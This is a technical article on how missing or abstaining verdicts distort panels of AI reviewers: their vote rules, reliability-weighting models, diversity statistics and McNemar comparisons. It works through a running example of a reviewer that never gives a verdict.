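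The 14.8-point error is surprisingly large for 9.7% missing data. On average, a comment lacked one or two of its 14 verdicts. If verdicts had been missing at random, the gaps would very rarely have kept a valid comment below eight votes, since most judges recognised more than 96% of valid comments. So many judges' verdicts were probably missing for the same comments. Comments about a range of lines are one likely cause, since the repair needed a special step for them.

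The four-vote rule is clearly better than the majority vote here, but its errors are less impressive next to those of very simple guesses. Calling every comment valid would have given a largest error of 13.5 points, which is smaller than the majority vote's on the unrepaired data. Guessing a precision of 91% for every model would have been off by at most 4.5 points, about the same as the four-vote rule on the unrepaired data. That guess relies on the human labels, but so did choosing four votes as the threshold. The four-vote rule also caught only 30.9% of the invalid comments, compared with 19.2% for the majority vote.

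AICET's project summary gives the 2.8-point error but omits that it comes from repaired data. Someone who applies the rule to raw output should expect an error closer to 4.4 points.

### What a unanimity rule proves

When a false pass would be very harmful, a panel may require every reviewer to approve. *VIVA LA VIDA* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) used this rule in a system that searches for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. The problem is to find the largest share of a two-way conversation that an adversary can erase while the message still gets through, which earlier work had placed between 3/5 and 2/3. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed every attempt presented as complete, and all three had to approve it. The program stored any error or unreadable reply as "not approved".

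Over three runs, which took 186 hours and cost $5,694, 12 attempts reached the panel and none passed. Ten of the 36 reviews, all from Claude, contained no judgement. The program could not parse eight of them, and the other two failed because of errors in the connection to the provider. Each of the ten fell on a different attempt, so 10 of the 12 attempts could not have passed even with a perfect proof. The runs finished normally, and nothing in their output revealed the problem. Xu and colleagues suspect that the program had trouble parsing Claude's structured replies, but they have not confirmed the cause.

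Claude lost 83% of its verdicts here, a larger share than Palmyra X5 lost in RefusalBench. But Claude's figure comes from only 12 items, and the losses apparently had technical causes.

The panel also appears to have succeeded in three cases, where Gemini approved an attempt that GPT rejected. Each attempt gave exactly 2/3 as the answer. Xu and colleagues conclude that a system with Gemini as its only reviewer would have announced a solution three times, and that disagreement between different models prevented this.

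That is plausible, but the unanimity rule adds no evidence for it. Claude gave a real judgement on only two attempts, so it must have given none on at least one of the three that Gemini approved. The panel would have blocked any such attempt even if GPT had approved it too. If two copies of reviewer D had replaced GPT and Claude, the rule would still have blocked all three attempts, but it would also have blocked any correct proof. The evidence comes from GPT's objections, which no expert has checked.

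Xu and colleagues also say that any rule stricter than accepting an attempt on one approval would have blocked the three attempts. But Claude gave no verdict, so each attempt had one vote for and one against. Requiring a majority of votes cast would block them only if a tie counts as a rejection.

A unanimous panel can have a zero false-pass rate because it is careful or because it is broken and passes nothing. To tell which, one would also have to give it correct proofs and see whether any pass.

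The system sends the reviewers' reasons back to the model that writes the proofs, so the false rejections also affected that model's feedback. For eight of the ten empty reviews, the stored reason was only that Claude had returned no parsed output. The system also collects useful statements from proofs and reviews in a shared library. Because the panel approved nothing, every review the library drew on was a critique of a rejected attempt, and 24 of the 93 stored statements came from these critiques. One was a correction to a faulty calculation, stored as if it were an established result. Xu and colleagues have not tested whether this harmed later attempts.

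They suggest storing abstentions separately from rejections and raising an error whenever a combined result includes an abstention. An unchecked proof would still not pass, but the operator would know why.

### Learned weights

Some methods weight each reviewer's votes by its estimated reliability instead of counting all votes equally, so they could in principle detect that D contributes nothing. None of the studies below reports a reviewer that gave no verdicts, so the claims about D in this part are derived from the studies' formulas. The experimental figures are reported results.

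The oldest of these methods is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979, which researchers use to combine answers from crowds of human annotators. As *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) sets it out, each reviewer $m$ has a table of probabilities $h_m(k \mid c)$, the chance that it gives response $k$ when the true label is $c$. If the reviewers' errors are independent once the true label is fixed, then

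$$\Pr(c \mid k_1, \dots, k_M) \propto p_c \prod_m h_m(k_m \mid c)$$

where $p_c$ is the share of items with label $c$. In the worked example, A rejects 28 of 40 faulty items and 6 of 60 good ones. A rejection from A therefore multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a pass multiplies them by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. The same goes for B and C. The starting odds are 40 to 60. After two rejections and one pass they are about 11 to 1, and after one rejection and two passes about 1 to 2. The model thus makes the same decisions as a majority vote and is right on 87 items.

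Next, "abstain" can be added as a third response. D gives it with probability 1 on both faulty and good items, so D multiplies the odds by 1 and doesn't affect the score. This also holds if the program records D's abstentions as rejections, because a reviewer that rejects everything also has a factor of 1. Learned weights can therefore undo the coding that ruined the unanimity rule, as long as D never gives a real verdict. If D gives even a few, its real rejections and its abstentions are recorded under the same code.

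When a reviewer abstains only sometimes, its abstentions can carry information. The selective reviewer in the first section abstained on 15 of 40 faulty items and 15 of 60 good ones, so its abstention multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.375/0.25 = 1.5. Half of the items it skips are faulty, compared with 40% of all items. *Doubly Robust Crowdsourcing* (2019) describes a version of the model in which labels go missing with some probability and the score adds up only the remaining labels. That version handles D correctly but omits the information in the selective reviewer's abstentions.

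When the true labels are unknown, a program can fit the model by guessing the labels, estimating the tables from those guesses, and repeating both steps. Both of D's abstention entries reach 1 after one round, because D abstains on every item whatever labels the program guesses.

The independence assumption causes more error than D does. When A, B and C all pass an item, the model estimates about a 2% chance of a fault, but in the example 8 of the 57 such items (14%) are faulty. The three reviewers tend to miss the same faults, and Kohli likewise found that unanimous agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

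#### Labelling functions that may abstain

Weak supervision, a family of methods for building training data from imperfect sources, treats abstention as normal. In the version called data programming, people write short rules, called labelling functions, that either label an item or abstain. A rule that looks for one suspicious word, for example, will abstain on most items. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) describes how the method then estimates the rules' accuracies without true labels, by fitting a probability model to their outputs.

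*The Word is Mightier than the Label* (2021) gives the model in a simple form. Rule $i$ labels an item with probability $\beta_i$, and a label that it gives is right with probability $\alpha_i$. The rule then contributes a factor that depends on its output:

| Output of rule $i$ | Factor |
|---|---|
| The right label | $\beta_i\alpha_i$ |
| The wrong label | $\beta_i(1-\alpha_i)$ |
| An abstention | $1-\beta_i$ |

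For D, $\beta$ is 0 and every output is an abstention, so the factor is 1 whichever label is true. D therefore has no influence, as in the Dawid–Skene model. But $\alpha$ also drops out of the factor, so every possible accuracy fits the data equally well. This is the same problem as the 0/0 in the first section. A program that refines an initial guess step by step may return that guess unchanged. If the guess was 70%, the output could list D as 70% accurate.

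Reporting coverage next to accuracy would show this. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) already treats each rule's coverage as a separate quantity, called "propensity". *Train and You'll Miss It* (2020) states that its model assumes abstaining sources do not affect the label, which is true of D but not of the selective reviewer.

Jain and colleagues' most accurate method also learns about each judge. It predicts that judge $j$ will call a share

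$$g_i v_j^+ + (1-g_i)(1-v_j^-)$$

of model $i$'s comments valid, where $g_i$ is the model's precision, $v_j^+$ is the share of valid comments that the judge recognises and $v_j^-$ is the share of invalid ones that it catches. With human labels for five models, its largest error on the remaining model was 1.2 points, and missing verdicts made almost no difference. If the program counted D's missing verdicts as "not valid", D's share would be 0 for every model. This fits a judge with $v^+ = 0$ and $v^- = 1$, which rejects everything, and D would then have no effect on the estimates of $g_i$.

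#### Weaver and FUSE

Weaver and FUSE apply these ideas to panels of AI reviewers, but neither has a separate value for abstention in its final votes. D's abstentions therefore have to be entered as numbers, which causes errors in some of the steps.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues designed Weaver for reviewers that score on different scales, so it first rescales each reviewer's scores $s$ to run from 0 to 1:

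$$s' = \frac{s - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}$$

For a constant column this is 0/0. Many programs would store the result as NaN, and checking whether NaN exceeds the pass mark normally returns false. D would then reject everything, without any error message.

Weaver next discards reviewers that are nearly constant. If between 20% and 80% of the answers are correct, it keeps only reviewers that pass between 20% and 80% of them. This removes D, whether the program has coded it as all passes or all rejections. If fewer than 20% of the answers are correct, Weaver discards only reviewers that pass more than 80%, so D would stay if coded as all rejections. Saad-Falcon and colleagues make this exception because a reviewer that rejects nearly everything may be highly accurate when nearly everything is wrong. If 10% of the answers were correct, D would appear to be 90% accurate. It would still have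 no influence if the estimates were exact, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues warn that near-constant reviewers can add noise to the estimation.

In tests of the filter, discarding reviewers that were mostly positive or mostly negative raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 79.4% to 85.2%. Most of the gain came from GPQA Diamond, where accuracy rose from 52.0% to 72.7%.

In FUSE, Lee and colleagues record every missing score as 0, the lowest value on a scale from 0 to 5. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, 8.63% of the scores from seven reviewers were missing, partly because of safety refusals. On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad's shortlist, 4.15% were missing, mostly because of length limits. FUSE chooses the best of 50 answers to each question, so the effect of the zeros depends on which answers receive them. If a reviewer refuses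 to score any of the 50 answers to a question, they all receive a zero from that reviewer, and its scores don't favor any of them. If it reaches its length limit only on the longest answers, the zeros count against those answers, even when they are right.

FUSE estimates each reviewer's quality from how its scores vary together with those of the others. If reviewers $j$ and $k$ are independent given the truth, the covariance of their votes is

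$$\Sigma_{jk} = (1-b^2)(2\pi_j - 1)(2\pi_k - 1)$$

where $b$ is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones. The balanced accuracy $\pi$ is the average of two shares, the correct answers that the reviewer passes and the incorrect ones that it rejects. A constant column has a covariance of zero with every other column, so D's $\pi$ comes out at exactly 1/2, the value for pure chance. That is a sensible answer, but Lee and colleagues discard only reviewers whose estimate is below 1/2. D would sit right on the boundary, and rounding error could decide whether it stays.

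If D stays, it weakens the next step, in which FUSE uses every possible group of three reviewers to estimate the chance that an answer is correct, then averages the results. In a panel of four, D belongs to three of the four groups, and each of those three has only two reviewers who give verdicts. In the worked example, which uses the reviewers' true error rates, keeping D raises the estimated chance of a fault after one rejection from 34% to 41%, although D adds no information. The decision is still to pass.

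D could also disturb the choice of pass marks. FUSE sets them by minimising a measure of dependence between reviewers, which involves dividing by the covariances. Lee and colleagues replace very small denominators with a small positive number, so D would not cause an error. But pairs that include D would contribute zeros, which other pairs generally do not, and this would make the panel look more dependent than it is.

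Leaving D's column out before fitting would avoid all of these side effects, provided that the log still separates abstentions from rejections.

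## Why a silent reviewer can look independent

In the worked example, voting raises accuracy from 82% to 87% because A, B and C make partly different mistakes. A is wrong on 18 of the 100 items, and B is wrong on only 11 of those 18. People who build panels therefore look for reviewers with different errors and measure the difference with several statistics. By some of these statistics, reviewer D, which abstains on every item, looks like the most independent member of the panel.

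### The case for mixing reviewers

*AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, compared all ten possible three-judge panels from a pool of five judges. The two most accurate panels each combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Panels with two models from the same company ranked lower. The comparison used only 243 samples, so the exact order may be partly due to chance.

Giving reviewers different instructions can also help. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) measured the bias of AI ratings of sentiment and toxicity. Panels of different models had less bias when their members also differed in other design settings, at every panel size from two to five. Adding a second judge helped most, and each further judge helped less. Panels that could include the same model more than once did worse.

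There are good reasons to want variety, but it is hard to measure because models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

### Counting effective votes

Kohli measured how much nine judges from seven model families really add to one another. Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. One hundred people had labelled every pair, and their most common answer served as ground truth. Kohli listed the items that each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation φ between the lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The effective number of votes is then

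$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\varphi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ is the mean of the correlations. The formula comes from survey sampling. It gives the number of independent judges whose average error rate would vary as much as that of the correlated panel. If the errors are uncorrelated, the result is $k$. If all the judges make identical errors, it is 1.

Kohli's mean correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the number of effective votes cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, on 71.8%. In a simulation, judges with the same error rates but independent votes reached about 94%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage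 points.

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs each combined judges from different families. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the count fell to 1.93.

Other studies have also found low counts. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had AI judges predict the results of A/B tests, experiments that compare two versions of something, and estimated that a 16-vote panel carried 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes. Judges that differed in model or prompt agreed with each other three to four times as strongly as they agreed with the real results. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found that ten judges, made up of five open-weight models with two prompts each, carried 3.5 effective votes.

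### What happens to the count when D joins

Suppose one reviewer is wrong on a share $p$ of the items, another is wrong on a share $q$, and both are wrong on a share $r$. The correlation between their errors is

$$\varphi = \frac{r - pq}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\,q(1-q)}}$$

For A and B, $p$ and $q$ are both 0.18 and $r$ is 0.11, so φ is 0.0776/0.1476, or about 0.526. The other two pairs have the same φ. The three reviewers therefore provide 3/(1 + 2 × 0.526) = 1.46 effective votes.

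D gives no verdicts, so its errors depend on how a program scores abstentions. The program could mark all of them as errors or none of them. Either way, D's errors don't vary from item to item, $q$ is 1 or 0, and the formula gives 0/0, so D's correlation with the others is undefined.

If the program stores NaN and the final count is also NaN, someone will probably notice. But a program may replace undefined correlations with zero to keep the calculation running. In this formula, zero means D's errors are unrelated to everyone else's, which is what a panel builder hopes to find. The mean correlation over the six pairs falls to 0.263, and the count rises to 4/(1 + 3 × 0.263) = 2.24.

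Kohli also used a version of the count, $k/\lambda_{\max}$, that doesn't assume all pairs have similar correlations. Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations, which measures the strongest pattern of shared errors. For A, B and C it is 2.05. Adding a row of zeros for D leaves it at 2.05 but raises $k$ from 3 to 4, so the count rises from 1.46 to 1.95.

The next table shows how much depends on the treatment of D. The votes of A, B and C are the same in every row.

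| Treatment of D | Effective votes | Eigenvalue version |
|---|---|---|
| Leave D out | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Skip the undefined correlations but count D in $k$ | 1.55 | no result |
| Replace the undefined correlations with zero | 2.24 | 1.95 |
| Give D random verdicts | about 2.2 | about 1.9 |
| Record D's abstentions as passes | 1.84 | 1.81 |
| Record D's abstentions as rejections | 2.84 | 1.81 |

Recording D's abstentions as rejections nearly doubles the count. A reviewer that rejects everything is wrong on exactly the good items, whereas A, B and C make two thirds of their mistakes on faulty ones. D's errors therefore correlate negatively with theirs (about −0.26), which counts as even better than independence under the formula.

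Filling many gaps with random verdicts can make a panel less accurate. Kohli gave unreadable replies a random label, which was harmless because they made up less than 0.1% of the judgements. If a program did this for all 100 of D's verdicts, they would be coin flips. They would raise the count, but they would also create ties on about half of the 21 items where A, B and C disagree. On average, the panel's accuracy would fall from 87% to 84% if ties count as rejections, and to 82.5% if they count as passes.

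More silent reviewers would make the count even more misleading. If every undefined correlation is set to zero, ten copies of D would bring the panel to 10.5 effective votes. Kohli's rule of thumb is to be cautious when the effective votes are fewer than half the number of judges. A, B and C fail this check, with a ratio of 0.49. Adding D alone raises the ratio to 0.56, so the panel passes.

Hossain and colleagues avoid the problem by using only items that every judge answered, which left 1,133 of their 1,195 pairs of responses. With D on the panel, no items would remain, so the failure would be obvious. They also report a different eigenvalue measure, $(\sum\lambda)^2/\sum\lambda^2$, which is 1.93 for A, B and C. If a program stored zeros for D's correlations with the others, adding D would raise the measure to 2.83 if the program stored D's correlation with itself as 1, and leave it at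 1.93 if it stored 0.

### Disagreement and agreement statistics

Some people measure variety by how often reviewers disagree, which requires no ground truth. A and B disagree on 14 of the 100 items. If "abstain" counts as a label, D disagrees with each of the others on all 100, and the mean disagreement over all pairs rises from 14% to 57%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. It is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

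where $P_o$ is the share of items on which two raters agree and $P_e$ is the share expected if they used their labels at the same rates but independently. A and B agree on 86% of items and would agree on about 55% by chance, so their kappa is 0.69. A rater that always gives the same label has a kappa of 0 with any rater whose labels vary, because the observed agreement exactly equals the chance agreement. If D's abstentions count as rejections, for example, D agrees with A on the 34 items that A rejects, and 34% is also what chance predicts.

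*Kappa Coefficients for Missing Data* (De Raadt, Warrens and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of handling missing ratings. One treats "missing" as an ordinary category, so an item with one missing rating counts as a disagreement and an item with two counts as an agreement. In simulations with two categories, where between 5% and 30% of a rater's ratings could go missing, this method always gave too low a kappa on average, which makes reviewers look more different than they are. De Raadt and colleagues recommend deleting items with a missing rating, which caused little bias. For D, deletion removes every item and leaves kappa undefined, while the extra category gives a kappa of 0.

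Kappa is also undefined for two copies of D if "abstain" is a label, because the observed and expected agreement are both 100%. In such cases, scikit-learn's *cohen_kappa_score* returns NaN by default, but users can choose another value. NaN is safer, because returning 0 would make two identical silent reviewers look unrelated.

Krippendorff's alpha handles D better if the abstentions are left blank. Krippendorff (2011) explains in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* that the method compares values within each item and drops any value that has no other to be compared with. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 0.69 for A, B and C, and adding a blank column for D doesn't change it because each item still has the same three values. If A and D were the only reviewers, A's verdicts would have nothing to be compared with, and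 alpha would be undefined.

| Statistic | A, B and C, with or without a blank D | "Abstain" as a label | Abstentions recorded as rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean disagreement between pairs | 14% | 57% | 40% |
| Mean kappa over pairs | 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

The figures for a blank D assume that the program skips undefined pairs. They are correct for A, B and C, but a reader who sees "four reviewers, alpha 0.69" would reasonably assume that all four had voted.

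Medical researchers also have to choose how to count abstentions. In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, raters could call a case "unassessable". When one rater did this and the other gave any real rating, the researchers classified the pair as an extreme disagreement. When they calculated Krippendorff's alpha, they treated "unassessable" as missing data. Both treatments are defensible, but a panel builder who wants independent reviewers could pick the first, which would make a silent reviewer look as if it strongly disagreed with the others.

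### When silence is evidence

Even when every reviewer votes, more effective votes don't always mean better decisions. Hossain and colleagues compared several panels of judges on 400 pairs of AI responses, where each judge had to pick the better response.

| Panel | Effective votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open-weight judges | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
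| Those three and three Gemini models | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| The same six and five open-weight judges | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The ten open-weight judges had more than twice as many effective votes as the best panel but were far less accurate, partly because ties counted as wrong. The mixed panel is some evidence in favour of diversity, since it beat the six leading models on their own. It was the most accurate panel on a second set of 300 pairs, at 71.3%, but on the first set the three strongest models did better by themselves.

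A more direct way to judge a reviewer is to ask how much each of its responses should change one's opinion of an item. The likelihood ratio measures this:

$$\text{LR} = \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{faulty item})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{good item})}$$

The Dawid–Skene model multiplies the odds of a fault by this factor, and under the model's independence assumption, the factor's logarithm is the proper weight for the response in a combined score. D's factor is 1, so its weight is log 1, or zero. Abstentions from a reviewer that skips a random fifth of all items also have zero weight. An abstention is uninformative if it is equally likely on good and faulty items, however often it occurs.

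A hypothetical reviewer E abstains on 30% of faulty items and 5% of good ones, a ratio of 6. Among the 100 items, E abstains on 12 faulty ones and 3 good ones, so an item that E skips has an 80% chance of being faulty, compared with 40% for items in general. E's abstentions would therefore help identify faulty items even if its verdicts were worthless.

E's abstentions could be most useful where the other reviewers are confident. A, B and C all pass the same 57 items, 8 of which are faulty. If E's abstentions depend only on whether an item is faulty, E will skip two or three of the 8 faulty items and two or three of the 49 good ones. An item that A, B and C pass and E skips therefore has about an even chance of being faulty, but a rule that ignores missing votes would pass it.

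This benefit depends on E detecting faults that the others miss. If E abstains only on faulty items that A, B and C already reject, its abstentions add no information beyond their votes. Estimating the ratio also requires ground truth, and 15 abstentions are too few for a precise estimate.

### Value on close votes

*Blind to the Pivotal Vote* calls items decided 4–3 pivotal, because those were the only decisions a replacement vote could change. The study covered 3,241 programs written by AI models, and the replacement vote came from running a fifth of each program's tests. Only 16.2% of the programs were pivotal, so a gain of 11.2 percentage points on them raised overall accuracy from 82.4% to 84.3%.

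The effective number of votes did not reflect this improvement, going from 2.61 to 2.57, a change that could easily be due to chance. The count is an average over all items, and most of them were not close. The opposite happens in the worked example, where D raises the count without improving any decision. D doesn't vote on any of the 21 pivotal items, which are the ones on which A, B and C split.

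In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, the tests alone were right on 87.6% of programs and the best judge on 87.2%, so both beat the panel even after the replacement improved it. The method is therefore useful mainly when some rule requires a panel. The study also warns that its results may not apply to verifiers that abstain.

Swapping in a different model can also make close votes worse. In *When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution*, Shu (2026) took seven answers from one model to the same problem, marked each right or wrong, and replaced one with an answer from a different model.

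| Model that gave the seven answers | Replacement model | Task | Pivotal cases | Change in accuracy on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Maths | 59 | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-4o mini | Maths | 51 | −11.2 points |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | GPT-4.1 mini | Code | 14 | −24.5 points |
| Doubao 1.5 Lite | GPT-5.4 | Code | 36 | +17.5 points |

The two maths experiments used the same two models in opposite roles, so the models' being different can't explain why one replacement helped and the other did harm. Shu gives an exact formula for the change:

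$$G = \frac{4}{7}\Big[P_3\,a_3 - P_4\,(1 - a_4)\Big]$$

$P_3$ is the share of pivotal cases in which three of the seven answers are right, so the majority is wrong. $P_4$ is the share in which four are right. The replacement model is right in a share $a_3$ of the cases with three right answers and a share $a_4$ of those with four. With three right answers, the replacement corrects the decision if it is right and it replaces one of the four wrong answers. The chance that it replaces a wrong answer is 4/7. With four right answers, it makes the decision wrong if it is wrong and it replaces one of the four right answers.

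When DeepSeek gave the seven answers, the majority was already right in 38 of the 51 pivotal cases, which left GPT-4o mini only 13 decisions to correct. In the other 38, GPT-4o mini was right only 58% of the time. The formula gives 4/7 × (0.255 × 0.462 − 0.745 × 0.421), which is −11.2 points.

Overall accuracy can be a poor guide to $a_3$ and $a_4$. In the first code experiment, GPT-4.1 mini was right 87% of the time, about as often as the model it was supposed to help. On the 14 pivotal cases, it was right only 36% of the time. Those cases came from nine tasks, so the size of the loss is very uncertain.

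Shu marked the answers against ground truth, which a working panel would not have. When Shu let the most common answer win, the loss in the second maths experiment shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant. Wrong answers to a maths problem tend to differ from one another, so an extra wrong answer rarely wins the vote. Reviewers that can only pass or reject don't have this protection, because their wrong verdicts on an item are all the same. For them, the larger loss, measured against ground truth, is probably the better guide.

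When Shu counted right and wrong marks, adding another answer from the panel's own model made no significant difference in any of the four experiments. This supports the idea that a panel's members must differ somewhat for voting to help. But a different model helps only if it is right often enough on the close items.

In the maths experiments, too, silence indicated a hard problem. DeepSeek sometimes gave no answer to the hardest problems because it used up its length limit, not because it declined to answer. In an early version of the first experiment, 44 of its 570 answers were missing. After Shu raised the limit and filled the gaps, the gain on pivotal cases rose from 23.3 to 24.2 points.

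### Removing one reviewer at a time

A leave-one-out test removes one reviewer, recombines the remaining votes and records what changes. It needs no new model calls. Its result depends heavily on the metric used. The results below are for the worked example, with undefined correlations set to zero and missing votes left out of the majority.

| Reviewer removed | Effective votes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
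| None | 2.24 | 87% |
| A (likewise B or C) | 2.22 | 83% if ties are rejections, 81% if they are passes |
| D | 1.46 | 87% |

D is by far the most valuable member when measured by effective votes, and A is almost worthless, even though A adds four to six points of accuracy and D adds none.

Effective votes and accuracy can also move in opposite directions when every reviewer votes. When Kohli removed GPT-4o mini from the panel of nine, effective votes fell by 0.08 but accuracy rose by 0.7 points. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered effective votes by 0.04 and raised accuracy by 1.3 points. Six of the nine removals improved accuracy. Most of these changes are small (0.7 points is seven items), but they give no reason to keep a judge just because it raises effective votes.

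Without ground truth, a leave-one-out test can measure only a judge's influence. Shaik and colleagues removed each of the three judges in their Office benchmark in turn and found that the other two disagreed on 11.1% of claims without Gemini, 14.0% without Claude and 22.0% without GPT-5.4. They concluded that each judge casts a deciding vote on a meaningful share of claims and that all three are worth keeping.

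However, the tie rate depends only on the two judges that remain. If GPT-5.4 had abstained on every claim, the other two would still have tied on 22.0% of them, and GPT-5.4 would still have looked like the most important tie-breaker. Here the judges did vote, so they did break the ties, but the test doesn't measure whether they broke them correctly, and random votes would have broken just as many.

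*Thumb on the scale* (2026) draws only the more modest conclusion that no single member drives its panel of four AI judges, which decides by the median of their rulings. Dropping one judge changed 3.8% of outcomes. When a single judge decided alone, replacing the model behind it changed 7.9%. The paper notes that dropping one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only judge, and that a fairer test would swap one panel member for a fifth model.

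D would pass that test, because removing it changes no outcomes when the program leaves out missing votes. A near-copy of A could also show little effect, since A would still cast much the same votes. Coverage distinguishes the two, because the copy would have 100 verdicts in the log and D would have none.

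## Comparing reviewers or systems when verdicts are missing

In the worked example, the majority of A, B and C is right on 87 of the 100 items, and A alone is right on 82. A standard test can show whether this five-item difference could be luck, provided every verdict is present. If some are missing, the same test can favour either the majority or A alone, depending on how the analyst counts the missing verdicts.

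### The exact McNemar test

The panel and A judged the same items, so each item falls into one of four cells.

| | A right | A wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 81 | 6 |
| Panel wrong | 1 | 12 |

The 81 items that both got right and the 12 that both got wrong don't favour either side. The gap comes entirely from the other seven, which statisticians call discordant pairs. If the panel and A were equally accurate in the long run, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either of them, like the toss of a fair coin. With $b$ pairs favouring one side, $c$ favouring the other and $m = b + c$, the exact McNemar test calculates how often fair coins would split at least this unevenly:

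$$p = \min\left(1,\; 2\sum_{k=0}^{\min(b,c)} \binom{m}{k}\frac{1}{2^m}\right)$$

For a split of 6 to 1, $p$ is 2 × (1 + 7)/128, or 0.125. Researchers usually call a difference significant only when $p$ is below 0.05, so these 100 items don't establish that the panel beats A. An unpaired test, which would treat 87% and 82% as results from two separate sets of items, would give a larger $p$ of about 0.33.

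The smallest $p$ that $m$ discordant pairs can produce is $2/2^m$, so a result needs at least six to be significant at the 0.05 level. With exactly six, all must favour the same side. Missing verdicts can easily leave a comparison with fewer than six discordant pairs.

The two totals alone don't determine the result of a McNemar test. In *Verifiers in the Loop*, Zhou, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026) tested a method that runs a compiler on a program while an AI model is still translating it into another language. On 100 programs, the full method produced 85 translations that compiled, and a version without one component produced 79. If the discordant pairs (programs for which only one version's translation compiled) split 6 to 0, $p$ is 0.03, but if they split 10 to 4, the gap is the same and $p$ is 0.18. Zhou and colleagues rightly used McNemar tests for this comparison, and anyone who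 publishes such a result should also give the two discordant counts.

The test can also save labelling work. When two reviewers give opposite pass/reject verdicts, exactly one of them is right, so only the items they disagree on need ground truth. For A and B that means labelling 14 items instead of 100. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, warns in its 2007 guidance that checking only the disagreements gives no valid estimate of either test's sensitivity or specificity (the shares of sick and healthy people it classifies correctly), because two tests that agree may both be wrong. Abstentions remove much of the saving, because an item on which one reviewer gives no verdict isn't a disagreement, and any analysis that includes it needs its label.

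### Comparing reviewers and comparing systems

People use the test for two purposes. In the example above, it compares the accuracy of two judges against ground truth, and a discordant pair is an item on which only one judge is right. It can also compare two systems that answer the same questions, with one reviewer grading both. A discordant pair is then a question on which the reviewer passes only one answer. This use needs no ground truth, but it shows only which system the reviewer passes more often.

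With D as the grader, any two systems tie. Suppose one system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the other answers 10. D never passes either system, so there are no discordant pairs and $p$ is 1. Coding D's abstentions as passes or dropping them would also give a tie.

Selective refusals distort this test much as they distort average scores. Suppose a grader would pass two systems on the same questions but refuses to grade eight of the first system's passing answers. Recording those refusals as fails makes all eight discordant pairs favor the second system, which gives a $p$ of 0.008 even though the systems are equally good.

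Some grading rules treat missing verdicts as passes. In Zhou and colleagues' formal setup, each check returns pass, fail or "not applicable", and a translation is good if every applicable check passes. Taken literally, this rule would count a translation as good even if no check applied to it. This didn't affect their results, since the compiler can check any finished program, but a version of the rule for AI reviewers should require at least one pass or fail verdict.

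### When one reviewer is silent

Comparing A with D shows how far the treatment of abstentions can move the result.

| Treatment of D's abstentions | Only A right | Only D right | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the items | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Count them as errors | 82 | 0 | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| Assume D would have been right every time | 0 | 18 | 0.000008 |

Dropping D's items leaves nothing to compare between A and D, so there is no estimate of their difference and no margin of error. Their $p$ of 1 could easily be mistaken for proof that they are equally good. A and B also get a $p$ of 1, but their 14 discordant pairs split 7 to 7, so the estimated difference is zero, with a margin of about seven percentage points either way.

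The score of 82 to 0 measures coverage. It would be the same however well D's model judged, because the log contains none of its judgements. A reviewer that tossed a coin for each item would also beat D, by about 50 to 0. The score is a fair comparison of how many right verdicts each reviewer delivers, but it is not evidence that A judges better than D.

### Reviewer E judges half the items

Partial abstention is harder to handle because there is some evidence to weigh. For example, a reviewer E, unrelated to the E of the previous section, might give verdicts on 50 of the 100 items.

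| | E right | E wrong | E abstains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 43 | 2 | 37 | 82 |
| A wrong | 4 | 1 | 13 | 18 |
| Total | 47 | 3 | 50 | 100 |

Three reasonable-looking analyses of this table lead to three different conclusions.

| Treatment of E's abstentions | Only A right | Only E right | $p$ | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the items (complete cases) | 2 | 4 | 0.69 | Which reviewer is right more often on the items that E judges? |
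| Count them as errors | 39 | 4 | 0.00000003 | Which reviewer delivers more right verdicts on the whole set? |
| Assume E would have been right every time | 2 | 17 | 0.0007 | Could E have beaten A if it had judged everything? |

These calculations are all correct, but an analyst who picked one after seeing the results could report that A is far better, that E is better, or that there is no significant difference.

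The complete-case result is also weaker than it looks because it is based on only six discordant pairs, so only a 6–0 split would have been significant. Even if E were considerably better than A on these items, the test would probably have missed it.

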